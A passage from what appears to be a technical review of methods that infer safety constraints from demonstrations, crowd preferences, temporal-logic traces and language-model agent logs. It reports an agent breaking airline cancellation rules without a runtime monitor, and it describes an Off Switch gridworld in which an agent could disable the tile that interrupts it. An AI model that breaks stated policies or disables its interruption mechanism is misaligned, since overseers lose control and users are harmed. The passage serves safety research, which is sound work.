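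Suppose the true rule allows each number to be anything up to 0.6, and a third driver has averages of (0.2, 0.2). CoCoRL then allows only the triangle whose corners are the three drivers' averages, which is 22% of the safe area. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. For any policy outside $\mathcal S$, there are rewards and constraints under which all the demonstrators behaved optimally and that policy is unsafe.

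The amount of over-restriction depends on the features. If the features count visits to each grid cell, a cell that no demonstrator entered has an average count of zero in every mixture, so CoCoRL forbids it, as does the rule that bans every unvisited cell.

Adding demonstrators with different goals enlarges the set. When rewards are also linear in the features, an optimal demonstrator can be found at a corner of the true safe area, and each new kind of goal can reveal another corner. Lindner and colleagues prove that the loss of reward from using $\mathcal S$ shrinks to zero as demonstrators are added, if their goals come from the same distribution as future goals. If the safe area has four corners, 146 demonstrators are enough, by their formula, to make the probability of any loss at most 10%. But ten constraints on ten features can produce on the order of 100,000 corners, which raises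 the number to about 14 million. This is a worst case, and far fewer may be enough in practice.

Estimating the averages also takes data. For two demonstrators, two features, one constraint and $\gamma = 0.9$, another of their bounds shows that about 3,700 runs per demonstrator are enough to ensure, with 95% probability, that the accumulated cost exceeds its limit by at most 0.1. Even then, individual trips can exceed the limit because the constraint is soft.

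A single unsafe demonstrator can make CoCoRL too permissive instead of too restrictive. If the data include a reckless driver at (1, 1), an equal mixture of Ann, Ben and this driver has averages of (0.6, 0.6). CoCoRL will classify that point as safe, whatever the true rule is.

### Results on grids and at a crossroads

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on 10 by 10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 cells that agents could visit only a limited number of times on average. Its policies were consistently safe, and their reward approached that of the best safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew. Three methods that learned rewards or penalties, including one that was given the demonstrators' true rewards, all produced unsafe policies.

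An idealised imitator, which kept a copy of every demonstrator's policy and picked the best one for each new goal, did exactly as well as CoCoRL on the same grid. This is expected because, with a linear reward, one of the best points in $\mathcal S$ is always a corner, and every corner is a demonstration. CoCoRL did better when the grid changed. The demonstrators had learned on a grid where 20% of actions were random. When the randomness was removed, copying them became unsafe, but CoCoRL's constraints still worked.

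The other test simulated a four-way intersection, with demonstrations from programs with different preferences about route and driving style. CoCoRL learned constraints from cars turning left or right and applied them to a car going straight on. It also learned among defensive drivers and then drove among very aggressive ones. It stayed safe in both cases and earned high rewards after about 200 demonstrations. The reward-learning method usually avoided crashes, but often ignored the limits on speed and distance to other cars when they conflicted with its goal.

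With few demonstrations, the optimiser sometimes found no policy in the small safe set. The car then stood still before the intersection and earned a reward of zero. Someone had to decide in advance that standing still was safe, so this fallback relied on a small specification that didn't come from the demonstrations. The test also used no human drivers.

### Shared constraints across tasks

If the goals differ but are known, a learner can use them to look for behaviour that people deliberately avoided. Chou and colleagues posed the problem of a constraint shared across tasks, such as a car having to avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) extends the problem to more complicated simulated control tasks. Its example is a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it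 is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

Their method forbids highly rewarding behaviour that the expert could have chosen but didn't. They report that with a single task, this usually leads to a constraint that forbids everything the expert didn't do. Demonstrations of other tasks correct some of these errors. A robot that only makes sandwiches may never open the dishwasher, so a learner might forbid opening it. Once the robot also clears the table, the demonstrations show that opening the dishwasher is allowed. Breaking plates stays forbidden if it would save time in some task and no expert ever does it.

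Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, drop the assumption that the goals are known. Their method, MOCI, receives an unlabelled mixture of runs from several types of expert and estimates both the types' preferences and the cells forbidden to all of them. It extends the maximum-entropy model that Scobee and Sastry used with a fixed reward. If $C$ is the set of forbidden cells, a run $\xi$ that avoids them has probability

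$$P(\xi \mid C) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, \frac{e^{R_k(\xi)}}{Z_k(C)},$$

where $p_k$ is the share of runs from type $k$, $R_k$ is that type's reward, and $Z_k(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R_k}$ over all permitted runs. The program repeats three steps:

1. It estimates which type produced each run. If a run has probability 0.08 under one type and 0.01 under another, and both types are equally common, the first type produced it with probability 89%.
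2. It adjusts each type's preferences to fit the runs that probably belong to it.
3. It bans unvisited cells with the greedy algorithm from the park example, but scores each ban on the runs of all types together.

In the test, one simulated expert liked grass, another liked rocks, and neither could enter water. MOCI could not ban a rocky cell that the rock-lover had crossed, even if the grass-lover avoided it. From ten runs by each expert, MOCI recovered their preferences and found the water, but it also banned some dry cells that neither had visited. On a 5 by 5 grid, its average squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods that assume a single type of expert.

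Modelling two types explains little of this improvement. When Shah and colleagues repeated the inference on 50 datasets with a single type, the error was 0.027, compared with 0.023 for two types. The results varied between datasets by more than 0.03. The larger gain over the older methods may come from estimating a reward at all.

The test also does little to resolve the original ambiguity between what experts are forbidden to do and what they dislike. Both simulated experts disliked water and were also barred from entering it, so they would have tended to avoid it even without the ban. Shah and colleagues warn that the algorithm will ban cells the experts merely disliked if its stopping threshold is too low. The user also has to choose the number of types, and the method can't represent limits that people occasionally exceed.

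### Safety judgements from a crowd

Instead of recording what people do, researchers can ask them which of two recorded runs they prefer. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, study comparisons from a crowd whose members have different goals but the same idea of danger. Nobody gives a reason, so a preference for one run may reflect its destination, its safety or both. Lin and Brown assume that each person's reward is

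$$r(s,a,z) = r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z) + r_{\text{share}}(s,a),$$

where $z$ stands for the person's unknown goal. The shared part is $-K$ for an unsafe action and zero otherwise.

If a run has $L$ steps and a goal can add or subtract at most $M$ per step, two runs can differ by at most $2LM$ in how well they serve the goal. If the penalty $K$ for an unsafe step is greater than $2LM$, a single unsafe step outweighs any such difference, so every demonstrator prefers any safe run to any unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons will also rank every safe run above every unsafe one.

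However, the learned reward still includes the demonstrators' goals, and the most common goal can dominate. With ten possible runs, the formula implies that a group supplying more than 90% of the comparisons determines the entire ranking. If most demonstrators want to go north, adding the learned reward to a new task of driving south will pull the car north.

Lin and Brown's program takes batches of comparisons, each batch from one person, and infers a code for that person's goal. It learns a policy, called a skill, for each code. For a new task, a higher-level policy chooses a skill at every step to maximise the new reward. If every skill avoids unsafe actions, so does every combination of skills, even though the program never isolates the safety part of any goal.

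Like CoCoRL, this approach builds new behaviour from behaviour that people accept, but switching between skills during a run is riskier than choosing one at random before it starts. Lin and Brown give an example in which one skill incurs a cost of 1 at the first step and another incurs a cost of 1 at the second. Each stays within a limit of 1 per run, but switching between them can bring the total to 2. Their safety argument therefore covers forbidden actions but not limits on accumulated cost.

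Two versions were tested on six simulated tasks, such as reaching a target without entering hazardous areas or moving in a given direction without exceeding a speed limit. In the table, a reward of 1 equals the reward of an agent that knows the true safety penalty, and a cost of 1 equals the cost of an agent that ignores safety.

| Method | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| New task's reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
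| Equal weight on new and learned rewards | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills, version with a learned reward | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Skills, version without one | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| True safety penalty known | 1.00 | 0.01 |

When one goal supplied ten times as many comparisons as each of the others, the average results for the skills hardly changed. With combined rewards, the imbalance lowered the average reward over different weights from 1.07 to 0.93 and raised the average cost from 0.35 to 0.45.

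The theorem doesn't explain these results, because the simulated penalty was smaller than the theorem requires. In the target-reaching task, people compared runs of 16 steps and the goal was worth at most 1 per step, so the penalty $K$ would have had to exceed 32. Lin and Brown used 10 because larger penalties made it harder for the agents to explore.

A small language test used a single request, to talk about a kind of pet, with prepared safe and harmful answers about birds, dogs and cats. Two simulated users ranked the animals in opposite orders but always preferred safe answers to harmful ones. An agent trained only on a new ranking chose harmful answers in 24% of cases. The agent with skills chose no harmful answers, but it matched the new ranking in 75% of cases, compared with 95% for the other agent. This is encouraging, but choosing between prepared answers to one request is far simpler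 than writing answers to any request.

### When the crowd ignores a danger

All the simulated users in these experiments recognised the same dangers, so the experiments didn't test what happens when most people overlook one. Suppose seven people in ten prefer a shortcut across a railway line because they don't know that trains use it, and the other three prefer the bridge. Lin and Brown's theory implies that a single reward model trained on these comparisons will rank the shortcut above the bridge.

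The skill-based method might fail even if only a minority ignores the danger. It copes well with unequal numbers because it keeps a separate skill for each kind of goal, including rare ones. If three people in ten like the shortcut, it may learn a skill that crosses the railway line, and the higher-level policy will have an incentive to use that skill whenever it saves time. Lin and Brown discourage using unusual skills, which may reduce this risk, but a skill learned from three people in ten is not very unusual. In an appendix, they consider people who agree on the costs but tolerate different amounts of cost. The only limit everyone stays within is then the most permissive one.

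The experiments included random mistakes, made by flipping some of the answers. Safety got worse as the share of flipped answers rose, while task performance hardly changed. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many comparisons, but when most people overlook a danger, they keep making the same mistake. If most people don't know that trains run on a railway line, more comparisons from the same group would only make the learner more confident that the line is safe to cross. Someone who knows about the trains has to supply that information separately.

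## Rules about order and timing: learning temporal logic from traces

At some railway crossings, a driver has to stop and look before driving on, and a photograph of her car on the tracks doesn't show whether she did. Similarly, suppose a machine has to stop within two seconds of an alarm. If it is still moving after one second, it may be complying, but if it is moving after three seconds, it has broken the rule. Its speed and position can be the same in both cases, so a set of forbidden speeds and positions can't express the rule.

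A designer could add a timer that counts the seconds since the last alarm. The rule then becomes an ordinary forbidden set, containing every state in which the machine is moving and the timer is above two. But she would have to know beforehand that the alarm matters, which is part of what the learner is supposed to infer. A learner that uses temporal logic can search for the events that matter and the order in which they have to happen.

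### Always, eventually and until

Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a run as a sequence of steps. At each step, some propositions from a fixed list are true, such as "alarm" or "stopped". Formulas combine these with "and", "or" and "not", and with four temporal operators:

- $\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$ ("always") requires $\varphi$ to hold now and at every later step.
- $\mathbf{F}\,\varphi$ ("eventually") requires $\varphi$ to hold now or at some later step.
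- $\mathbf{X}\,\varphi$ ("next") requires $\varphi$ to hold at the next step.
- $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ ("until") requires $\psi$ to hold now or later, and $\varphi$ to hold at every step before that.

With one step per second, the alarm rule is

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{alarm} \rightarrow (\text{stopped} \lor \mathbf{X}\,\text{stopped} \lor \mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\,\text{stopped})\big).$$

Signal temporal logic (STL) uses measured quantities and time windows, so the rule becomes shorter: $\mathbf{G}(\text{alarm} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\,(v \le 0.1))$, where $v$ is the speed in metres per second. An STL formula also has a robustness, the margin by which a trace satisfies it. A positive robustness means that the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative one means that it doesn't. Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement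 Learning*, list the rules for calculating it, which include these:

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| $x \ge c$ | $x - c$ |
| not $\varphi$ | minus the robustness of $\varphi$ |
| $\varphi$ and $\psi$ | the smaller of the two |
| $\varphi$ or $\psi$ | the larger of the two |
| always $\varphi$ | the smallest value of $\varphi$ over time |
| eventually $\varphi$ | the largest value of $\varphi$ over time |

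If a robot's distances from a person are 3.0, 2.4 and 2.6 metres, it satisfies "always at least 2 metres" with robustness 0.4, because 2.4 is the closest it came. If its speeds at zero, one and two seconds after an alarm are 1.2, 0.5 and 0, it satisfies "eventually at most 0.1 within two seconds" with robustness 0.1.

To compute the robustness of "$\varphi$ until $\psi$", we take the smaller of $\psi$'s robustness at each time and $\varphi$'s lowest robustness up to then, and keep the largest result. For example, suppose a gripper must hold a part with at least 10 newtons of force until the part is at most 0.05 metres above the table. The forces are 12, 11 and 13 newtons, and the heights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01 metres. The last time gives the largest result. The height margin is then 0.04 and the lowest force margin so far is 1, so the robustness is 0.04. If we measured the height in millimetres,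 its margin would be 40 and the robustness would be 1. Changing the units can change the size of the robustness but not its sign.

### Why the smallest formula is "true"

The idea of inferring such rules from records comes from software. *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) inferred how programs should use a software interface from recordings of programs using it. Such rules are often about order. For example, a program must open a file before reading it.

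For LTL, the survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* defines the standard task as finding the smallest formula that every good trace satisfies and every bad trace breaks. A formula's size is the number of different subformulas it contains. A 2018 method by Neider and Gavran uses a logic solver to check whether any formula of size 1 fits, then size 2, and so on until one does. Without the preference for small formulas, the task would be trivial, because a program could write down where each good trace differs from each bad one and join these differences into a long formula. That formula would fit the examples perfectly without describing any general pattern.

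If there are no bad traces, this search stops at the first step, because the formula "true" has size 1 and every trace satisfies it. Observing more compliant traces doesn't change this, just as observing more law-abiding cars could not rule out "no limit".

Rajarshi Roy and several co-authors proposed a remedy in 2022. Someone sets a maximum size $n$, and the program looks for a formula that meets three conditions:

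1. Every recorded trace satisfies it.
2. Its size is at most $n$.
3. No other formula that meets the first two conditions is strictly stronger, meaning that it allows only some of the traces this one allows.

The program starts with a formula that accepts all the recorded traces. To find a stronger one, it generates negative examples that the next formula must reject, and it stops when it can't find a stronger formula that still accepts every trace.

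Suppose that in every recording, a machine's guard is always closed and the machine stops after a few steps. With a maximum size of 2, "always guard closed" and "eventually stopped" both meet the three conditions. Neither implies the other, so the program could return either. With a maximum size of 5, it can return a rule that requires both.

The size limit therefore determines how much the formula generalises. If the limit is too small, the formula may leave out part of the rule, and if it is large enough, the strongest formula is a list of the recorded traces, which forbids everything else. Even with a sensible limit, the program will forbid opening the guard if nobody opened it during the recordings.

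### Learning a task under a known safety rule

Another way to exclude "true" is to supply the safety rule and learn only the rest. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) use the example of an underwater robot that must visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, in either order. Scientists demonstrate the task and provide a safety rule, such as "if the robot enters a coral reef, it must leave at the next step". The program learns a probabilistic automaton, which assigns a probability to each possible next event. More probable traces represent ways of doing the task that the demonstrators prefer.

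The program first arranges the demonstrations in a tree, with a branch for each sequence of events. It then merges nodes that seem to have similar continuations. Merging makes the automaton accept traces that nobody demonstrated, some of which may be unsafe. If the program merged the node before a visit to the reef with the node after it, the visit would become a loop, and the automaton would allow the robot to stay in the reef indefinitely.

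Watanabe and colleagues prevent this by giving each node a second label that records the trace's status under the safety rule. The label is "clear" before the visit and "must leave now" after it. The program may merge two nodes only if their labels match. Watanabe and colleagues prove that if every demonstration is safe, every trace the final automaton accepts is safe too.

One could also learn the automaton without the rule and remove the unsafe traces afterwards. This is just as safe, but it distorts the preferences. If the automaton gives an unsafe move a probability of 50% and two safe moves 40% and 10%, removing the unsafe one raises the others to 80% and 20%, although nobody demonstrated them in those proportions.

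Watanabe and colleagues report that, in their experiments with mobile robots and robot arms, the learned automata never included unsafe behaviour, as the proof guarantees. The supplied rule replaces an unlimited number of negative examples, but only for dangers that someone thought to include. If the rule covers coral but the scientists forgot about fishing nets, merging can still produce a trace that leads into a net.

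### The tightest number

Finding the strongest formula is simpler when we know the rule's form and only a number is missing. Suppose three recordings of a robot near people have minimum distances of 2.1, 2.4 and 3.0 metres, and the rule has the form "always at least $c$ metres away". A recording with minimum distance $d$ has robustness $d - c$ for this rule, so all three recordings satisfy it as long as $c$ is at most 2.1. The strongest rule is "always at least 2.1 metres away", because it implies every other rule of this form that all three satisfy.

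A program can't find this rule by maximising robustness, because the loosest rule has the largest margins. With $c = 0$, the margins would be 2.1, 2.4 and 3.0 metres. TeLEx, a method published by Jha and colleagues in 2019, instead uses a tightness measure that favours formulas the traces satisfy only narrowly, so it can learn the missing numbers from positive examples alone.

The tightest rule depends on the closest recording. If the data includes one recording in which a careless operator let the robot come as close as 0.6 metres, the rule becomes "always at least 0.6 metres", even if a thousand other operators kept more than 2 metres away. More recordings can lower the number but never raise it. If the true requirement is 2 metres, the original three recordings give a rule that is slightly too strict, and adding the careless one makes it far too loose.

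We could let the program ignore one recording. It would then ignore the careless operator's and go back to a minimum distance of 2.1 metres. But if no operator had been careless, it would ignore the recording at 2.1 metres and set the minimum at 2.4. The right number of recordings to ignore depends on how many operators were careless, which we can't tell from the distances alone.

A rule with two unknown numbers may not have a single tightest version. In the earlier example, the robot's speed fell from 1.2 to 0.5 and then to 0 metres per second in the two seconds after the alarm. "At most 0.5 metres per second within one second" and "stopped within two seconds" both fit exactly, and neither implies the other. Someone has to decide whether slowing down quickly or stopping completely matters more, or require both.

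### Learning a policy and a limit together

Labelled violations remove much of this ambiguity. Yifru and Baheri try to keep the number of labels small by learning a policy at the same time as the rule. Their method starts with ten safe traces, ten unsafe ones and an STL template of the form "always not unsafe", in which some of the numbers are missing. It then repeats these steps:

1. The program chooses the numbers that best separate the safe traces from the unsafe ones. It minimises the average of two error rates, the share of safe traces that break the formula and the share of unsafe traces that satisfy it. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which predicts from the numbers already tried which ones are worth trying next.
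2. It trains a policy by reinforcement learning. Each step that breaks the current formula costs 1, and the limit on the total cost is zero.
3. It runs the policy 50 times, and an expert labels each run as safe or unsafe.
4. If enough runs are safe (90% in two of the experiments and 75% in the third), it stops. Otherwise, it adds the 50 runs to the data and starts again.

This is an efficient way to find limits that are too loose. If the learned speed limit is too high and going faster earns more reward, the policy will tend to drive at the learned limit, and the expert will label the runs unsafe. But if the learned limit is too low, the policy stays below it, all the runs are safe, and the program stops without detecting the mistake.

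The method was tested on three simulated tasks. In the first, a robot circles between two boundaries whose positions are unknown. In the second, it has to reach a series of goals while avoiding eight circular hazards, so the program has to learn 16 coordinates. In the third, a cheetah-like robot runs under an unknown speed limit. The table gives the average reward and then the average cost per run at the end of training.

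| Task | No safety rule | True rule known | Rule learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 111.3 / 390.3 | 54.9 / 1.4 | 57.0 / 8.4 |
| Goals and hazards | 28.2 / 48.8 | 11.5 / 4.9 | 16.5 / 24.3 |
| Cheetah | 10,371 / 957.6 | 2,676 / 1.7 | 2,115 / 0.6 |

The learned rules reduced the cost greatly on the circle and cheetah tasks, but only by half on the task with hazards. Yifru and Baheri write that the method reached zero violations per run on two of the three tasks, which doesn't match the averages in their table. The costs in the last column may count violations of the learned limits instead of the true ones, because training used the learned limits.

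Some of the learned limits were too strict and others too loose. On the circle task, the true boundaries were at −1.20 and 1.00. The learned boundaries, −0.93 and 1.06, were too strict on the left and slightly too loose on the right. For the cheetah, the learned speed limit was 3.35 and the true one was 3.21. The learned formula still classified every trace in the evaluation data correctly, which implies that no trace had a top speed between the two limits.

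The program located some of the hazards almost exactly but placed one 0.6 units from its true position. Each hazard has a radius of only 0.4, so the learned circle covers about a seventh of the real one. The formula still misclassified only about 5% of traces on this task. As with the constraints learned for highway driving, a low error rate doesn't show that the boundary is in the right place.

The program needed an average of 9, 17 and 6 rounds on the three tasks, or roughly 450, 850 and 300 labels. A program with access to the true rule supplied the labels in these experiments, so they contained no mistakes. The template also fixed much of the rule in advance. For example, it specified eight circular hazards of radius 0.4 and left only their positions to be learned.

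All three rules are written in temporal logic, but they only forbid sets of positions or speeds. None of them involves order or a time limit, and Yifru and Baheri restrict the method to formulas without time windows. Their experiments therefore don't show that the method could learn the two seconds in the alarm rule.

### Error rates for inferred formulas

In *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a statistical method to find how often an inferred formula is wrong, without assuming any particular distribution for the data. They collected 2,000 trajectories of a simulated robot arm for each of two tasks, labelled by whether the arm succeeded. They used 60% to learn the formula, 20% to calibrate it and 20% to test it. Their program learns the formula's structure as well as its numbers, including the time windows.

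Conformal prediction gives each calibration trace a score for how badly its true label fits the formula. The score is 0 if the formula classifies the trace correctly with room to spare, 1 if the robustness is too close to zero to be clear, and a larger number if the formula is clearly wrong. For a new trace, the program tries each possible label $k$, finds the score $E_k$ that the trace would have with that label, and compares it with the scores $E_1, \dots, E_n$ of the calibration traces:

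$$p_k = \frac{(\text{number of calibration traces with } E_i \ge E_k) + 1}{n+1}$$

It keeps every label whose $p_k$ is above a chosen error rate $\alpha$.

Suppose there are 199 calibration traces, of which 193 score 0, five score 1 and one is clearly misclassified. A new trace satisfies the formula by a wide margin. If its true label were "failure", it would have the highest score, so $p_k$ for "failure" is $(1+1)/200$, or 1%. With $\alpha = 2\%$, the program rules out "failure" and predicts success. For a borderline trace, both labels score 1 and $p_k$ is $(6+1)/200$, or 3.5%, so the program keeps both labels.

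The labels kept are guaranteed to include the true one with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Li and colleagues also use a smoothed version of this calculation during training, so that the program learns formulas with fewer doubtful cases. On the test data, this reduced the share of misclassified traces from 1.25% to 0.5% for placing one block in a basket, and from 5.4% to 2.2% for placing two blocks in order.

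Like the error bound for AutoSpec's rules, this guarantee may fail if conditions change. Training a robot to satisfy the formula changes its behaviour, so the guarantee is more useful for monitoring a fixed system than for training a new one.

The guarantee also covers the labels and not the rule itself. For the task with one block, the learned formula is

$$\mathbf{G}_{[17,19]}\big(99.9 < x < 147.1 \,\land\, 59.6 < y < 90.0\big),$$

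which requires the block to be inside a box for the last three steps. It allows the block to go anywhere before that.

In the other task, the arm had to put block A in the basket and then block B. The learned formula requires only that block A stay inside a box from step 24 to step 38. Li and colleagues consider this sufficient because block A's position was enough to tell successes from failures in their data. They are right if the formula only has to sort these recordings, but as a specification for a robot, it leaves out block B and the order of the blocks. A robot could satisfy it by delivering block A and then stopping.

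### When chance affects the outcome

Even a cautious robot can slip on ice, so a rule there has to limit the probability of a bad outcome. A single trace can't show that probability. In *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025) therefore learn from Markov chains instead of traces. Each chain gives the probability of every transition under a particular policy, and someone has to label it as good or bad.

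The program goes through LTL formulas in order of size and calculates the probability that each chain satisfies each one. It looks for a formula whose lowest probability among the good chains is at least 0.05 above its highest among the bad ones, and sets the threshold halfway between the two. If no single formula works, it tries combinations.

On a simulated frozen lake, the good policies had learned to reach a campsite and avoid holes, and the bad ones had learned only to reach the campsite. From ten of each, the program inferred in under two seconds that the probability of never falling into a hole must be above 0.76. This rule identifies the right danger, but its threshold isn't a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. For illustration, suppose the worst good policy stays out of the holes with probability 0.98 and the best bad one with probability 0.54, and the threshold is the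 midpoint, 0.76. If we used worse bad policies, the best of which stayed out with probability 0.10, the threshold would fall to 0.54, and a policy that falls into a hole in 45% of its runs would pass.

When the task was to reach campsite a and then campsite b, the program learned that the robot should probably reach both, in either order. As with the two blocks, the shorter formula was enough to separate the examples. To learn the order, a program needs an example that gets everything right except the order, such as a policy that reliably visits b first and never returns to it.

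Roy and colleagues also used the program to compare two versions of a protocol for exchanging secrets. With up to five pairs of secrets, it found that the versions differed in which party was likely to learn the other's secret first. With more than five, it found no formula that separated the versions, and because the search is exhaustive, none exists within its limits on size and nesting.

### Faulty recordings

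Recordings can contain errors. If a sensor misses an alarm, a machine that stopped correctly seems to have stopped for no reason. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) assumes that at most $k$ values in each trace are wrong and that $k$ is known. It counts a recording as fitting a formula if the formula holds on at least one trace that differs from the recording in at most $k$ values. The method needs labelled traces of both good and bad behaviour, and the user can specify which propositions the formula must contain.

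The number of possible corrections grows quickly with the number of errors allowed. A trace with ten steps and three propositions contains 30 values, which gives 31 possible traces if at most one value is wrong, but 31,931 if up to four are. In the experiments, there were few possible corrections because the errors affected only one proposition during a known part of the trace.

In one test, the true rule was that if a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. In three out of four cases, the program learned a rule in the opposite direction, that if the air conditioning is on, the room must be occupied. A controller that never turned on the air conditioning would satisfy the learned rule even while people sat in the heat. One that cooled an empty room would violate it, although the true rule allows that.

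None of the formulas learned in this test or in six others exactly matched the true one. In one case, "$x_0$ never happens" became "$x_0$ doesn't happen at the first step". If $x_0$ meant opening a valve, the learned rule would allow it at any time after the first step. Fahim and colleagues call their results preliminary, but their formulas tended to be closer to the true rules than those of an existing method that assumes the recordings are correct, so allowing for errors seems to help. The formulas would still need careful review before being used to enforce safety.

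### Asking about the right traces

When several formulas fit the same recordings, the quickest way to choose between two is to find a trace that satisfies only one and ask a teacher whether that trace is acceptable. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, build a learner around such questions. The teacher doesn't have to understand temporal logic to answer them, whereas some earlier methods asked the teacher whether a whole formula was correct and, if it wasn't, for a trace that showed why.

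The program lists all formulas up to a certain size that agree with the labels so far, and takes one of the smallest as its hypothesis. It then picks another formula from the list and looks for a trace that one of the two accepts and the other rejects. If there is no such trace, the two formulas are equivalent and the program drops the second one. Otherwise, the teacher labels the trace, and the program removes every formula that disagrees with the label, which always includes one of the two and often many others.

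In one example, a robot has to deliver each object before picking up another. At one point, the current hypothesis is that every pickup must be followed later by a delivery, and the rival hypothesis is the true rule. The program constructs the trace "pickup, pickup, deliver". This trace satisfies the current hypothesis because a delivery follows both pickups, but the user rejects it, so the hypothesis is wrong. Recordings of a robot that always did its job properly would never contain this trace.

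The teacher can also give hints in ordinary language, such as "the object should be delivered after a pickup". With this hint, the program found the rule after 16 labels instead of 20.

Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 target formulas with a simulated teacher. It identified all 36 targets when it compared the hypothesis with every rival. Starting from ten labelled traces, it needed an average of 6.2 more labels when it could invent any sequence of events, and 2.5 more when it could use only sequences that were possible in a given environment. It chose among up to 5.1 million formulas. Correct hints reduced the number of labels by up to 16%. With incorrect hints, it still found the target if it used them only to decide which rivals to consider first.

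This result is much better than those of the methods that learn from fixed recordings, and it covers rules about order. But the guarantee holds only if the program's list of formulas includes the true rule and the teacher labels every trace correctly. If a person accepted "pickup, pickup, deliver" by mistake, the program would permanently remove the true rule from its list.

The list of propositions must also include everything the user cares about. If it covers only pickups and deliveries, no formula can express whether the robot drops an object on the way, and the program will never construct a trace to find out whether the user cares about that.

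## Language-model agents: learning safety rules from warnings and labelled traces

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as a booking system, a search engine or a program that runs code. The model chooses a tool and its inputs, receives the result and chooses again. An airline's agent might look up a reservation, check whether the passenger has already flown, cancel the booking and pay a refund. The agent's trace is the list of these calls and their results.

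Whether an agent can safely cancel a booking depends on which booking it is and what the agent found out beforehand. A safety specification for an agent is therefore usually a condition on a sequence of tool calls and their results.

### A rule for cancelling a flight

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, turn an airline's policies into formulas about traces. One policy allows the agent to cancel a reservation only if the passenger hasn't flown any part of it:

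$$\forall c \in \text{Cancel}\;\ \exists c' \in \text{CheckNotFlown}:\quad c' \prec c \;\land\; c'.\text{reservation} = c.\text{reservation} \;\land\; c'.\text{result} = \text{true}$$

One formula requires every cancellation to follow a check of the same reservation showing that nobody has flown yet. Another requires the refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the reservation, so the agent can't make up a figure. Temporal logic can express the order of events, but these formulas also compare the inputs and results of individual calls.

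This formula still doesn't quite match the airline's policy. It would accept a check on Monday and a cancellation on Friday, even if the passenger flew on Wednesday. This hardly matters in a ten-minute chat, but the rule for an agent that works for days would also need to limit the time between the check and the cancellation.

In Soteria, a language model writes a plan, and a verifier checks it against the formulas before the agent calls any tool. A monitor then checks each call and blocks any that would break a formula. Without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in nine of 50 airline tasks and completed 52% of the tasks without a violation. With Soteria, it completed 88% without a violation. None of the four models tested with Soteria broke a rule on any of the study's 207 tasks, as expected given that the monitor blocks violations.

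But the monitor can only enforce the formulas it has. A language model drafted them from the policy documents, and people then compared them with the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. When He and colleagues audited their results, they still found that some formulas misstated the policy and others were missing. They list the need for formal specifications as a limitation of the method.

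### Most systems still need written rules

Soteria is typical in this respect. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for agents, and calls specification the bottleneck. Only eight of the studies focus on specification, and most of those translate a requirement that someone has already put into words.

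Translation is unreliable. On one benchmark, 96.1% of GPT-4o's formal descriptions of planning problems had valid syntax, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. These figures may not carry over to safety rules, but they show that a formula can have valid syntax but the wrong meaning.

Systems that learn from traces often take the rule as given too. ProbGuard, for example, learns how likely an agent is to soon break a rule it has been given. One exception in the review is LogicGuard, in which a second language model analyses the runs of an agent playing Minecraft and proposes constraints in temporal logic. Dantas and colleagues call the automated extraction of rules from demonstrations "nascent" and suggest inferring rules from traces labelled safe or unsafe.

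Some researchers avoid inferring rules. AgentPex, the program in *Willful Disobedience* (2026), uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and the user's request. The model may include only rules that the text states directly, and it returns an empty list if there are none. This keeps invented rules out, but the program can't find rules that nobody wrote down.

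Unlabelled logs would not fill the gap. If the airline's agent always checked the flight status and greeted the customer before cancelling, we could not tell from its records which habit matters for safety. The two methods below also learn from signals of when the agent did harm.

### Learning from a one-bit warning

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gives an agent a task and a visible reward, but judges it by a hidden score that also counts safety. The agent never sees this score. It only receives a warning when a step was dangerous, without any explanation. The method, called EPO-Safe, repeats four steps:

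1. The language model reads its current rules and writes a complete plan of action. It does this three times per round, or five times in the tests without a grid.
2. The program carries out each plan and records the reward and any warnings.
3. The model looks through the attempts, compares those that led to warnings with those that didn't, and suggests what was dangerous.
4. It writes a new list of at most ten rules in plain English, which replaces the old one.

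The model's weights never change, and only these rules carry over between calls. At the start, the only rule is to reach the target efficiently. The task is the constrained problem from the beginning of the report, with each warning counted as a cost of 1 and the cost limit set to zero, but the model's reasoning replaces the mathematical optimisation.

Gallego tested the method on five small grids from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a collection that Leike and colleagues published in 2017:

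- In Side Effects, a box blocks the way. Pushing it straight down traps it in a corner, while a detour of two steps allows the agent to push it sideways.
- In Off Switch, one tile stops the agent half the time. A button disables this tile, and the agent should leave the button alone.
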